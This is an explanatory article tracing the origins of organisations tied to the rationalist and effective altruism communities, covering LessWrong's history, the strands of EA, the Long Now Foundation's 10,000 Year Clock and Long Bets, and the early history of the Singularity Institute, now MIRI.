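# Organisations around the rationalist and effective altruism communities: GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, the Long Now Foundation and others

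## The two communities and the ways an organisation can be tied to them

The rationalist community is a loose social movement that formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias (2006) and LessWrong (2009), among people who hoped to learn to reason better. Many of them worry that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and then act on what they find. Some give a tenth of their income to malaria charities, while others work on animal welfare or on preventing catastrophes. The two movements overlap heavily, and the organisations around them include the charity evaluator GiveWell, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI.

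People often describe these organisations as having a common origin. Max More, who helped to start the transhumanist movement of the 1990s, wrote in a comment on Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, that Silicon Valley later "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". Two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and four other currents into a single "bundle" that they trace to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts their grouping.

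More's remark is about descent, while the bundle is mainly about shared ideas. Shared ideas are poor evidence of who founded an organisation, because it can adopt an idea years after its founding. Tracing where each organisation came from requires dates, names and records of payments, which make sense only alongside the history of the two communities.

### From the extropians to LessWrong

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine*, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute in California. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a participant, recounts this in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* and suggests that the institute's email list mattered more than its conferences. He remembers the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Anders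 Sandberg, then a neuroscience student, as among the list's more thoughtful regulars in the mid-1990s. In 1998 Bostrom and the utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the movement academic respectability that the extropians lacked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on AI, also posted on the extropian list. In April 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a separate list for people interested in the singularity, the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. He approved every subscriber himself. Its successor, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", had its first email on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. A person's shock level measures which future technologies they can consider without alarm, and someone at level two can calmly think about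 exploring the galaxy (Yudkowsky, *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, 2000).

These lists shared members. SL4's chat room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's, and SL4's administrators disclaimed any affiliation but acknowledged "considerable overlap" among the regulars. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was legally established in July 2000, five months after the first SL4 email.

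The big argument on SL4 was whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said dangerous, and eventually convinced a subscriber who later wrote *My recollection of how this all got started*. The same subscriber remembers exasperating Yudkowsky by failing at some basic reasoning about probability. According to LessWrong's page on its history, Yudkowsky then tried and failed to teach the list Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. He went quiet and worked on AI safety alone, but made less progress than he wanted, so he decided to teach people to reason well in the hope that some of them would become the researchers the problem needed. The community's main writer was therefore worried about AI first, and took up the teaching of better reasoning as a way to address that worry. This order helps explain several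 of the organisations.

Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality. An early snapshot of the site shows 21 contributors. Bostrom, Hanson, Finney, Sandberg and Yudkowsky came from the transhumanist mailing lists, but the contributors also included academics without that background, such as the economist Justin Wolfers and the philosopher Michael Huemer. According to the blog's *About* page, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

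Early readers took Overcoming Bias for an Oxford project. Three days after the first post, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) called the blog part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom had founded in 2005. POSIWID's *Overcoming Bias* (2007) described it as "hosted by" the institute. The blog did have ties to the institute, but they were limited. Bostrom directed the institute, and LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists Sandberg as a research fellow there and Hanson as a research associate. But Hanson's disclaimer on the blog says that it had several "supporting" organisations and that none of them paid anyone to write. That fits the Oxford institute well enough but fits Yudkowsky less well, since his own page about the blog, also titled *Overcoming Bias*, credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute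 with supporting his work.

Yudkowsky wrote a post a day from August 2007 to May 2009 and drew, by his count, around a quarter of a million pageviews a month. His essays on probability, bias and clear thinking, which readers came to call the Sequences, outgrew Overcoming Bias, the blog where he published them. LessWrong went live in February 2009 with his old posts and some recruits from SL4, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Readers of the new site could vote posts up and down, and anyone with enough points could publish. The Oxford institute again lent its name. LessWrong's first "About" page described the site as "brought to you by" the institute, with a disclaimer that neither the institute nor the university endorsed the contents. A company called Trike Apps hosted and maintained the site.

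At its peak LessWrong had over 15,000 pageviews a day. By then members were also gathering in person. They held a rationality "minicamp" in the summer of 2011, and some settled in shared houses in Berkeley, California. Around 2013 many of the best-known writers stopped posting, some to work for the organisations and some to write their own blogs. A new team relaunched the site in 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021.

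In between, the community survived more as a social circle than as a website. In a 2016 definition preserved on the Alignment Forum, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had become the community's most popular meeting place, described rationalists as people who met through reading LessWrong and who befriend, work with and date one another. By that definition, liking Bayes' theorem or fearing AI is not enough to make someone a rationalist.

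### The strands of effective altruism

*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) dates the formation of effective altruism to 2008–2012, when at least four small communities merged. The movement has no founding blog and no single founder. Jacy Reese Anthis, who belonged to one of these communities as a teenager, does not present the account as complete. Two of its dates are wrong. It dates LessWrong to 2006, which is when Overcoming Bias began, and it dates the start of GiveWell's partnership with its largest donors to 2014 instead of 2011.

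The donors around GiveWell were the most practical of the four. A group of colleagues in finance had tried to research where to give and found that good data on charities often did not exist. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, began working on the question full time with money from the others, according to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In 2011 GiveWell partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

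The Oxford group started from moral philosophy. Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin a suit to save a drowning child should also give up luxuries to save distant strangers. The philosopher Toby Ord applied the argument to his own life. He calculated that by living on a student's budget throughout an academic career he could pay to cure about 42,000 people of blindness, at roughly £24 each. In November 2009 he, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income. By the end of the first year, 64 people had pledged a total of $21 million. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started the careers service 80,000 Hours in 2011. The phrase "effective altruism" came from a vote that year on a name for the two projects' umbrella charity.

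Felicifia was a forum for utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness and suffering that result. Seth Baum opened it as a community blog in December 2006, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper built a new version in 2008. It was tiny, but its members discussed earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate the salary) and the suffering of wild animals well before any organisation worked on either. Ord, MacAskill and the researcher Carl Shulman took part. So did Sam Bankman-Fried, later the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who according to the EA Forum credits Felicifia with introducing him to the movement.

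The rationalists were the remaining strand, and how much they contributed is disputed. Contact began early, with Shulman writing for both Overcoming Bias and Felicifia. In *Felicifia a utilitarianism forum*, LessWrong readers shared a Felicifia thread on whether the Singularity Institute was the best charity. In December 2010 LessWrong users competed to write the best short case for efficient charity, and Alexander won. But in March 2012, when Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and donor, asked in *A Name for a Movement?* what to call the movement he belonged to, he listed GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and three smaller projects, and no rationalist organisation.

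A year later, in 2013, the first EA Summit brought staff from GiveWell and the Oxford groups together with staff from the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for seven days in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kaufman's list reflects one member's view and proves little alone, but together with the founding dates it suggests that the two communities merged. GiveWell and the Oxford pledgers had their own purposes before they joined the rationalists at the summit.

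### Expected value, existential risk and longtermism

Expected value is one of three ideas that recur in arguments over what these organisations should fund. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can fund either project A, which will certainly save 10 lives, or project B, which has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected value of A is 1 × 10 = 10 lives, and that of B is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives. A donor who goes by expected value alone chooses B, despite its 99% chance of achieving nothing.

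The recommendation depends on that 1%. If the true chance is 0.4%, B saves only 8 lives on average and A is the better choice; the break-even point is 0.5%. Unlike the effect of a mosquito net, the chance that a one-off gamble succeeds can't be measured in a trial, so the figure is somebody's judgment. A sceptic could halve it twice, reversing the recommendation, without being obviously wrong.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits the Oxford institute with bringing the concept to the public, though people on the SL4 mailing list were discussing such risks before it opened. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Bostrom made an early argument for it in 2003, when he wrote that a future civilisation might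 contain so many happy lives that even a delay in reaching it would be an enormous loss.

When the two are combined, work to prevent extinction looks like Project B with the 2,000 replaced by everyone who might ever live. A number that large can outweigh almost any certain benefit, however small the probability. Longtermists see this as a reason to take small probabilities seriously, while critics see it as a warning that the method has stopped giving useful answers.

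Effective altruism included both outlooks early on. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one cause connected with the far future, AI or existential risk (they could choose several), according to the EA Forum's figures. In 2022, 34.3% of the movement's funding went to longtermist causes and existential risk.

### Four kinds of tie

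An organisation counts as founded by the community if its founders were already members when they started it. It is spun out if it began as a project inside another of these organisations. It joined later if its founders set it up independently and people, ideas or money drew it in afterwards. It is separate if it shares themes or acquaintances with the communities but did not originate in them or take its direction from them. "The community" can mean the rationalists or the effective altruists, so a charity founded by Oxford pledgers counts as founded by the effective altruism community but not, for that reason alone, by the rationalist one.

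The founders' earlier membership is the best evidence of a tie, if it is dated. Email archives and lists of contributors show who took part and when, and Alexander's definition helps to avoid counting every casual reader. Strictly speaking, nobody could belong to the rationalist community before November 2006. The Singularity Institute is therefore an awkward case, because it is six years older than the community its co-founder later created.

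If an organisation's founders already had a plan and a budget when they first met the rationalists, the rationalists may have changed the organisation but cannot have started it. If they first met in the founding year, as with GiveWell, the rationalists' influence is harder to judge, and it matters whether the founders had already written down their plan.

An organisation's first funding shows who was willing to risk money on it at the start. This is weaker evidence than membership, because donors often fund strangers, and a listed supporter may have given no money, as was the case on Overcoming Bias. Legal parentage, meaning whose charity held the bank account and paid the salaries, settles whether an organisation was spun out, but not where the parent came from. If the parent itself joined later, the organisation's connection to the rationalists comes through the parent's history.

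These are the organisations concerned, in order of founding.

| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Now Foundation | 1996 | Stewart Brand, Danny Hillis, Brian Eno and others | San Francisco Bay Area |
| Singularity Institute, now Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | Atlanta |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 (closed 2024) | Nick Bostrom | Oxford |
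| GiveWell | 2007 | Holden Karnofsky, Elie Hassenfeld | New York |
| Giving What We Can | 2009 | Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Bernadette Young | Oxford |
| 80,000 Hours | 2011 | William MacAskill, Benjamin Todd | Oxford |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2011 | William MacAskill, Toby Ord and colleagues | Oxford |
| Good Ventures | 2011 | Cari Tuna, Dustin Moskovitz | San Francisco Bay Area |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 2011 as a partnership; own name 2014; independent 2017 | GiveWell and Good Ventures | New York and San Francisco Bay Area |
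| Center for Applied Rationality | 2011–12 | Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith, Andrew Critch | Berkeley |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2017 as the LessWrong team; own name 2021 | Oliver Habryka and colleagues | Berkeley |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 (closed the same year) | Sam Bankman-Fried and staff of the FTX Foundation | Bahamas |

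## The Long Now Foundation

The Long Now Foundation is a nonprofit in San Francisco that encourages people to think in spans of thousands of years. Its best-known project is a mechanical clock designed to run for 10,000 years, which engineers are building inside a mountain in Texas. The foundation is the oldest organisation in the table above, and it is not an offshoot of longtermism, though both are concerned with the distant future.

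The idea came from Danny Hillis, a computer designer who co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded life stories, Hillis recalls that when he was a child, people imagined the year 2000 as a real time they would live to see. Thirty years later, in the 1990s, he noticed that they still could not think past it, as if the future had shrunk by a year every year of his life. Stewart Brand, a writer and publisher, also told him that New College, Oxford, had replaced its old beams with wood from trees planted long before for that purpose, a story Hillis admits may be apocryphal. Hillis had spent his career making machines faster, and he decided to build a very slow one as a counterweight.

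Hillis started an email conversation about the clock among his friends in 1994, according to Long Now's timeline. Several of them feared he was having a mid-life crisis, including John Brockman, who admits as much and who published an interview with Brand as *The Clock of the Long Now* (1998). *Wired* printed Hillis's essay on the clock in 1995. *Clock in the Mountain*, by founding board member Kevin Kelly, quotes the essay, in which Hillis wanted a clock that would tick once a year, with a hand that moved every century and a cuckoo that came out every millennium. Brand credits the futurist Peter Schwartz with the figure of 10,000 years, roughly the age of civilisation, but Hillis remembers picking it himself for the same reason.

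Brand contributed the organisation. He argued that if a clock could catch people's attention, holding it would take an institution like a library, which would store important information for as long as the clock lasted. In 1996 he incorporated a nonprofit called Clock/Library, with the friends from the email conversation as its board. The musician Brian Eno had already suggested the name "Clock of the Long Now" for the machine, and in 1997 the organisation became the Long Now Foundation. Eno's phrase describes a present that extends beyond a person's own lifetime into the past and the future, so that they feel responsible for more of it.

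Most of the people on that board had known Brand or one another for years. Brand had published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a do-it-yourself handbook of the counterculture, in 1968. The Computer History Museum's *Stewart Brand* lists what he started next, including the Hackers Conference in 1984, the early online community called the WELL in 1985 and Global Business Network in 1987. Global Business Network was a consultancy that wrote scenarios of the future for large companies. Schwartz co-founded it after running scenario planning at Shell. Kelly had edited the *Whole Earth Review*, worked on the launch of the WELL and then helped to start *Wired*, as his biography for Long Now's *Long Conversation 02020* (2020) recounts. (The foundation writes years with five digits, to be ready for the year 10000.)

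At first, Global Business Network paid for Brand's time, and Disney, where Hillis had gone to work, paid for his. Donors gave another hundred thousand dollars for an office and staff. The founders, the plan and the first funding were in place ten years before Overcoming Bias, so neither the rationalists nor the effective altruists, who came later still, can have started the foundation.

### The 10,000 Year Clock

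Hillis has designed three machines so far, each funded by a different wealthy man. Jacqui Safra funded an eight-foot prototype, which the builders finished moments before midnight on 31 December 1999. It now stands in London's Science Museum, though Kelly concedes that at times nobody has wound it. Nathan Myhrvold paid for the second machine, an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets). Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is paying for the third, the full-size Clock, and provided the mountain in west Texas that houses it.

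The Clock hangs in a vertical shaft 500 feet deep. *Time in the 10,000-Year Clock* (Hillis, Seaman and colleagues, 2011) describes its basic timekeeper, a pendulum. Each full swing takes ten seconds, and the mechanism advances by one tick every 30 swings, or five minutes. The pendulum should stay accurate to within 0.8 seconds a day, which adds up to about one tick a year. If that error always ran in the same direction and nothing corrected it, the Clock would be almost 35 days wrong after 10,000 years.

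The Clock uses the Sun to correct its time. At solar noon, when the Sun is at its highest, a beam of light enters the mountain and heats a sealed chamber of air, and the rising pressure moves a piston. The piston adds a tick if the beam arrives before the Clock reaches noon and removes one if it arrives after. The mechanism never corrects more than one tick a day.

This works only if the Clock can predict when solar noon should come, and solar noon shifts by about half an hour over the year relative to a steady clock. Astronomers can calculate this shift in advance, so the designers worked it out for all 10,000 years and encoded it in the shape of a rotating part called a cam.

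The Earth's rotation is also slowing, which lengthens the day by about 1.8 milliseconds per century. After 100 centuries, a day would be 0.18 seconds longer than now. Days over that period would be 0.09 seconds longer on average, which adds up to 3.8 days over 3.65 million days. The Clock's calendar follows the Sun, so it accounts for this drift. The motions of the Moon and planets do not follow the Earth's rotation, so a second cam subtracts the expected slowing before the Clock shows their positions.

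Hillis and colleagues estimate that the Clock could recover after more than a century without sunlight, for example following a volcanic eruption. If it drifted by one tick a year, it would take 144 years to be 12 hours out. If sunlight returned before then, it would correct the Clock by one tick per sunny day until it reached the correct noon. If the Clock drifted by more than 12 hours, it would settle on the wrong noon and its calendar would be a day out.

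Hillis found the power supply the most interesting problem. The difference in temperature between day and night can keep the pendulum going for ever, but he wanted people to wind the Clock so that they would have a part in it. He therefore designed the mechanism to keep time without displaying it. The dials will show the date and time of the previous visit until visitors turn a wheel to bring them forward to the present. Visitors can also wind the chimes, ten bells that ring in a new order each time. Ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 orders, enough for one a day for about 9,935 years.

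Metal parts that hardly move can fuse together over centuries, and oil dries out or collects grit. The bearings are therefore ceramic and run without lubricant.

The Clock has taken far longer to build than its builders forecast. Work at the site began with test drilling in 2009. Installation started in February 2018, when Fortune (2018) put Bezos's contribution at $42 million. That year Alexander Rose, the foundation's executive director, expected about a year of installation and a year of testing before the first visitors, according to GeekWire. In February 2024 Hillis expected the Clock to be fully working "in the next few years", and nobody had settled how visits would work. In May 2026 Create Digital's *Constructing the Clock of the Long Now* described it as still under construction and, citing *Wired*, gave the cost as $57 million.

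Hillis writes in *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* (2024) that the foundation has never spent its own money on building the clocks, and that it does not own or maintain them, apart from what it displays at its bar in San Francisco. This is a narrower role than in many accounts, which call the Clock a Long Now project, and in the 2011 paper on its timekeeping, which names the foundation as the builder. Hillis says the foundation ran the overall programme and gave the idea enough credibility to attract funders, but the Texas Clock would cost more to look after than it can afford. Brand reported in 1998 that Doug Carlston, one of the first board members, thought designing an institution to care for the Clock might be harder than designing the Clock itself.

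The foundation bought its own site, 180 acres on a mountain in eastern Nevada, in 1999. Hillis had intended the Texas machine as practice for a Clock there, but it became so elaborate that it turned into the real one. The Nevada site is now a nature preserve for bristlecone pines, some of them about 5,000 years old. The climate scientist Anne Heggli has collected data there and in the valleys on either side since 2012, using eight stations that take readings every ten minutes. In September 2026 the foundation presented her results in *Art & Science at the Nevada Bristlecone Preserve* (2026), along with a documentary about an artwork on the site, *Centuries of the Bristlecone*.

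### Languages, species and talks

Brand's library, which grew out of a worry that digital records decay quickly, never became a building on the scale of the Clock. In *Escaping the Digital Dark Age* (Brand, 1999), he warned that tapes and CD-ROMs last about ten years, and that files can become unreadable sooner because the machines and programs that read them disappear. The foundation held a conference on the problem in 1998, and a project to preserve the world's languages came partly out of it.

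The Rosetta Project collects documentation of languages and puts it on a disk that people can read without a computer. In 2003 the US National Science Foundation gave it $1 million to extend the collection to 2,500 languages, which it did by 2005. It is one of the few foundation projects to have had a clear target and met it. An early version of the disk left Earth in 2004 on a European spacecraft, also called Rosetta, which came down on a comet in 2016. By January 2017, however, the foundation described the project as being on "life support", dependent on general funds and the occasional small grant. By contrast, PanLex, a database of word translations that joined Rosetta in 2011, had its own offices in Berkeley by 2015 and was fully funded in 2017.

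Other projects left the foundation or became inactive. Revive and Restore, which explores bringing back extinct species with biotechnology, started in 2013 and was becoming a separate charity in 2017. Stewart Brand's website still lists it among his current work. The All Species Project set out in 2000 to catalogue every living thing and ran out of money three years later, though the foundation considers the biologist E. O. Wilson's Encyclopedia of Life a continuation of it. Most of the digital preservation work, called Long Server, was dormant by 2017 for lack of funding and staff.

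The foundation's talks have continued since Eno gave the first in 2003, and the monthly series Brand hosted became its most successful way of reaching the public. According to its *Donate* page, more than 400 people have spoken and over 19 million have watched or listened online. The Interval, its bar, café and event space, opened in 2014 and receives 30,000 visitors a year. These figures measure reach, not changes in how the audience thinks. Membership starts at $12 a month, and outside foundations sponsor some events, such as *On Interdependence* (2026), an October 2026 conversation between the producer Baratunde Thurston and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, which the John Templeton Foundation supported.

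### Long Bets

Long Bets is a public register of predictions that people back with money. Brand and Kelly started it in 2002 to hold forecasters accountable for their predictions, as Kelly explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. According to Business Insider, two grants from Bezos paid for the launch, seven years before drilling began for the Clock.

Anyone can publish a prediction for a $50 fee if it runs for at least two years and comes with an argument. A challenger can turn it into a bet. Both sides stake the same sum, at least $200 each, and name a charity. The stakes count as charitable donations from the day of the bet (WIRED, *Wanna Bet*, 2002), so neither bettor can get the money back. The foundation holds and invests it until the bet ends, then pays the winner's charity.

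Long Bets' most famous wager was between the investor Warren Buffett and Protégé Partners, a New York firm that invested in hedge funds. Loomis (2008) gives the terms in *Buffett's bet*. Buffett predicted that from 1 January 2008 to 31 December 2017 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a portfolio of funds of hedge funds after all fees. Protégé chose five such funds. Each side put up $320,000. The combined $640,000 bought a bond, held by the foundation, that would be worth $1 million at the end of the bet (Fortune, 2011). Buffett named Girls Inc. of Omaha as his charity, and Protégé named Absolute Return for Kids.

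Ted Seides, who had initiated the bet for Protégé, conceded before the ten years were up. Morningstar quotes him as writing, "For all intents and purposes, the game is over. I lost." The index fund returned 125.8% over the decade, while the hedge-fund portfolios returned between 2.8% and 87.7%, according to GuruFocus' *Revisiting Warren Buffett's Bet on the S&P 500* (2018). The money went to Girls Inc. of Omaha. The written terms were clear enough that the loser could not dispute the result, but one decade cannot settle whether hedge funds are ever worth their fees.

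Long Now (2013) announced the results of smaller bets on whether Russia's software industry would lead the world (it did not), on a five-year fall in the miles Americans drive, and on whether the process for electing US presidents would change by 2012 (it barely did).

In a bet that is still pending, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Mitchell Kapor, a founding member of Long Now's board, bet against him. Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* and described the bet as the first that the foundation would administer. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, on a question that Barnett (2020) had opened.

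### Links to the rationalists and effective altruists

Long Bets is also the foundation's clearest link to the two communities, which both like precise predictions and public bets. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question, also writes on LessWrong. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist whom many rationalists read, reviewed the service in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. He found that it had "never really caught on", partly because its website had been close to unusable for several years.

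In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had looked for a name for the effective altruism movement in 2012, asked how sure a bettor must be for a bet to send more money to a favourite charity than a donor-advised fund would. Such a fund invests a donation until the donor chooses a charity. According to Kaufman's summary of the rules, the winner's charity receives both stakes and half of the investment income.

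If a donor has $1,000 and investments double over ten years, the money becomes $2,000 in the fund. In a bet, the two $1,000 stakes earn another $2,000, and the winner's charity gets the stakes plus half the earnings. The donor's charity therefore receives $3,000 after a win and nothing after a loss, so the donor needs a two-thirds chance of winning to break even. Gwern guessed that the foundation's cautious investments might return 3% a year at best. At that rate, a win pays only about $2,344, and the donor needs to be about 85% sure of winning to match the fund's $2,000. This calculation treats money that goes to the opponent's charity as wasted, which is reasonable only if the donor thinks little of that charity.

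In a comment preserved with *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the person who wrote the original Long Bets software accepted Kaufman's analysis but thought it missed the purpose, because people do not make long bets to raise more money for a charity. He said Buffett could have written a cheque, but wanted to make a point in public, and the bet held him accountable for it.

These links are slight. A few members of the two communities used the service, wrote about it or forecast one of its bets, and none of this gave anyone from either community a say in how the foundation works. Rose spoke in 2011 at Singularity University, but that Californian training organisation was never part of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The foundation's talks have had more than 400 speakers, so a rationalist or an effective altruist on that list would be weak evidence of influence. Judged by the four kinds of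 tie, the foundation is separate from both communities, though it shares a subject with them.

### Long-term thinking and longtermism

Longtermism and the foundation's "long-term thinking" differ in the same way that Kaufman and the programmer differed about what a bet is for. Many longtermists choose between projects by comparing numerical estimates of their expected effects on the far future. Suppose a grant would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 800 lives on average. If a trillion more people might live in the future, the same grant is worth another 100,000.

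The founders never set out to produce such numbers. In his 1995 essay, Hillis says he cannot imagine the future but cares about it. In 2024 he wrote that the Clock helps people to picture a future "unconstrained by specific predictions". The foundation calls itself a cultural institution and gives its mission as fostering long-term thinking and responsibility. Eno says that civilisations with a longer sense of the present look after things better. People who take this view do not need to know what will matter in 5,000 years, because it is enough to keep things in repair and pass on the habit.

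Many of the foundation's interests follow from this. Rose studies how the world's oldest organisations have survived. Brand's 2026 book, *Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One*, is about the people who keep boats, machines and armies working. The foundation's journal covers similar projects. *A Library to Die For* (Hill, 2026) describes Future Library, an artwork near Oslo to which writers give manuscripts that will stay secret until 2114. At the 2026 ceremony the novelist Amitav Ghosh delivered "Letter to My Grandson"; his grandson will be 89 when he can read it. No estimate of lives saved would favour this project, but its supporters value it because people will have to return to the same forest every year and keep a promise that others made.

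The two outlooks also differ in scale. The foundation looks 10,000 years back and 10,000 years ahead. Longtermists often count everyone who might ever live, and most of the expected value in their arguments lies far beyond the Clock's lifetime. Kelly calls the choice of 10,000 years optimistic because it assumes that civilisation is only halfway through its journey, whereas longtermists who work on extinction start from the fear that the journey could end this century. The foundation does consider such dangers. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it held an online event on dealing with rare but predictable threats to civilisation. But avoiding catastrophe is one of its many themes and does not decide what it funds.

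The case for comparing projects depends on whether anyone can foresee the effects of present actions over centuries. If rough estimates are possible, declining to compare projects is wasteful. At the price Toby Ord used when planning his own giving, about £24 a person, Bezos's $42 million could have paid to cure more than a million people of blindness. If such estimates are mostly guesswork, as sceptics of longtermism argue, it may be wiser to invest in people and institutions that can respond to whatever happens. But without any measure of success, it is hard to tell a project that changed how people think from one that they merely enjoyed.

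Critics of the Clock have focused on that difficulty. The political scientist David Karpf dismissed it as a waste of time in *Wired* in 2020, which Europa Star's *The Mysteries of Time* found odd for a magazine known for its faith in technology. According to InternetUA's *Годинник на 10 000 років* (2026), the philosopher Graeme A. Forbes calls the Clock useless in practice because it will coordinate nothing, unlike the Greenwich clock, which helped nineteenth-century railways run on time. Forbes thinks its value is purely symbolic. The article also makes a more serious charge, that thinking in millennia could make people care less. On that scale, railways, countries and institutions all look temporary, and a person who sees them that way may feel no duty to them. The article's attack on the Clock's accuracy is weaker. It gives the greatest error as 12 hours, but Hillis and colleagues expect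 the Clock to stay within five minutes as long as it detects one solar noon a year. Twelve hours is the limit beyond which the Clock would lose count of the days.

Hillis would accept that the Clock is a symbol. When asked why anyone should build it while the world has urgent problems, he answers that we have nothing that connects us to the future as the pyramids connect us to the past. Against the charge of indifference, he reports that he often meets people who had never taken 10,000 years seriously until they heard about the Clock, which led them to think about their duties to later generations. Brand made a similar prediction in 1998, suggesting that people used to thinking so far ahead would probably put more money into schools. Hillis, who invented the Clock, relies on anecdotes, and the critics who fear apathy rely on philosophical argument, so neither side has measured the Clock's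 effect on people. Hillis also believes that much of the Clock's value comes from hearing its story, and that a real machine gives the story weight. Since the Clock is unfinished, any effect on the public so far has come from the story and the prototypes.

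## The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its founders started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence because they wanted to build a superintelligence themselves. MIRI is central to the history of the rationalist community, although it existed before the community did.

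### From building AI to fearing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, at 17. He then believed that a machine smarter than people would solve humanity's problems, and that the sooner someone built one the better. By 2000 he had written *The Plan to Singularity*, which set out how to reach that goal, and *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design he rushed to publish in time for a conference. On 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses provided the money. Five weeks later Yudkowsky marked large parts of his plan obsolete, because he now had an institute and a different idea of how to build the AI.

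The idea was a "seed AI", a program that a small team could write and that would then repeatedly improve its own code, getting better at doing so each time. From 2000 to 2006 the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that would reliably act for humanity's good. The tax forms suggest that he had the dangers of AI in mind well before 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, though short histories often date his concern to that year. At first he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, and he only gradually came to think the problem was harder than that.

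Few people could help Yudkowsky with the problem, and his essays on reasoning were partly an attempt to find more. Some of the essays were directly about AI. In late 2008 he debated Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky believed one AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, while Hanson believed many competing groups would advance together. MIRI later published the debate as a book. Yudkowsky was more cautious on LessWrong, which banned discussion of the institute and of friendly AI when it opened, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*.

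LessWrong drew recruits to the institute, including two readers, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, who ran it one after the other from 2011 to 2023. Yudkowsky also attracted donors with a long serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published between 2010 and 2015. Four people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 told the institute they had first come across it through the novel.

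The institute is older than the community and did not join it from outside, because Yudkowsky built the community around the problem the institute worked on. It therefore fits none of the four kinds of tie.

### The Singularity Summits and a new name

From 2006 to 2012 the institute was best known for the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI. The first took place at Stanford University and was partly funded by the investor Peter Thiel. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called it a "coming-out party" for transhumanism in the Bay Area. The speakers included both enthusiasts and sceptics. The summits brought the institute's concerns to scientists and investors whom it would not have reached through mailing lists.

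The organisation behind the summits was small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Michael Vassar, its president, left at the start of 2012 to run a medical research company, and Muehlhauser, who had become executive director, wanted to concentrate on mathematics. In December 2012 the institute sold the summit, along with its own name and web address, to Singularity University. A month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

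### The mathematical programme

Under Muehlhauser, the institute held workshops for mathematicians and hired some who did well. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, set out its research programme with Benya Fallenstein in 2014 and took over as executive director the following year. According to the online biography *Nate Soares*, a paper he co-wrote in 2014 introduced the term "AI alignment". His appeal on the EA Forum in the summer of 2015 raised $631,957 from 263 donors, the institute's largest fundraiser up to then.

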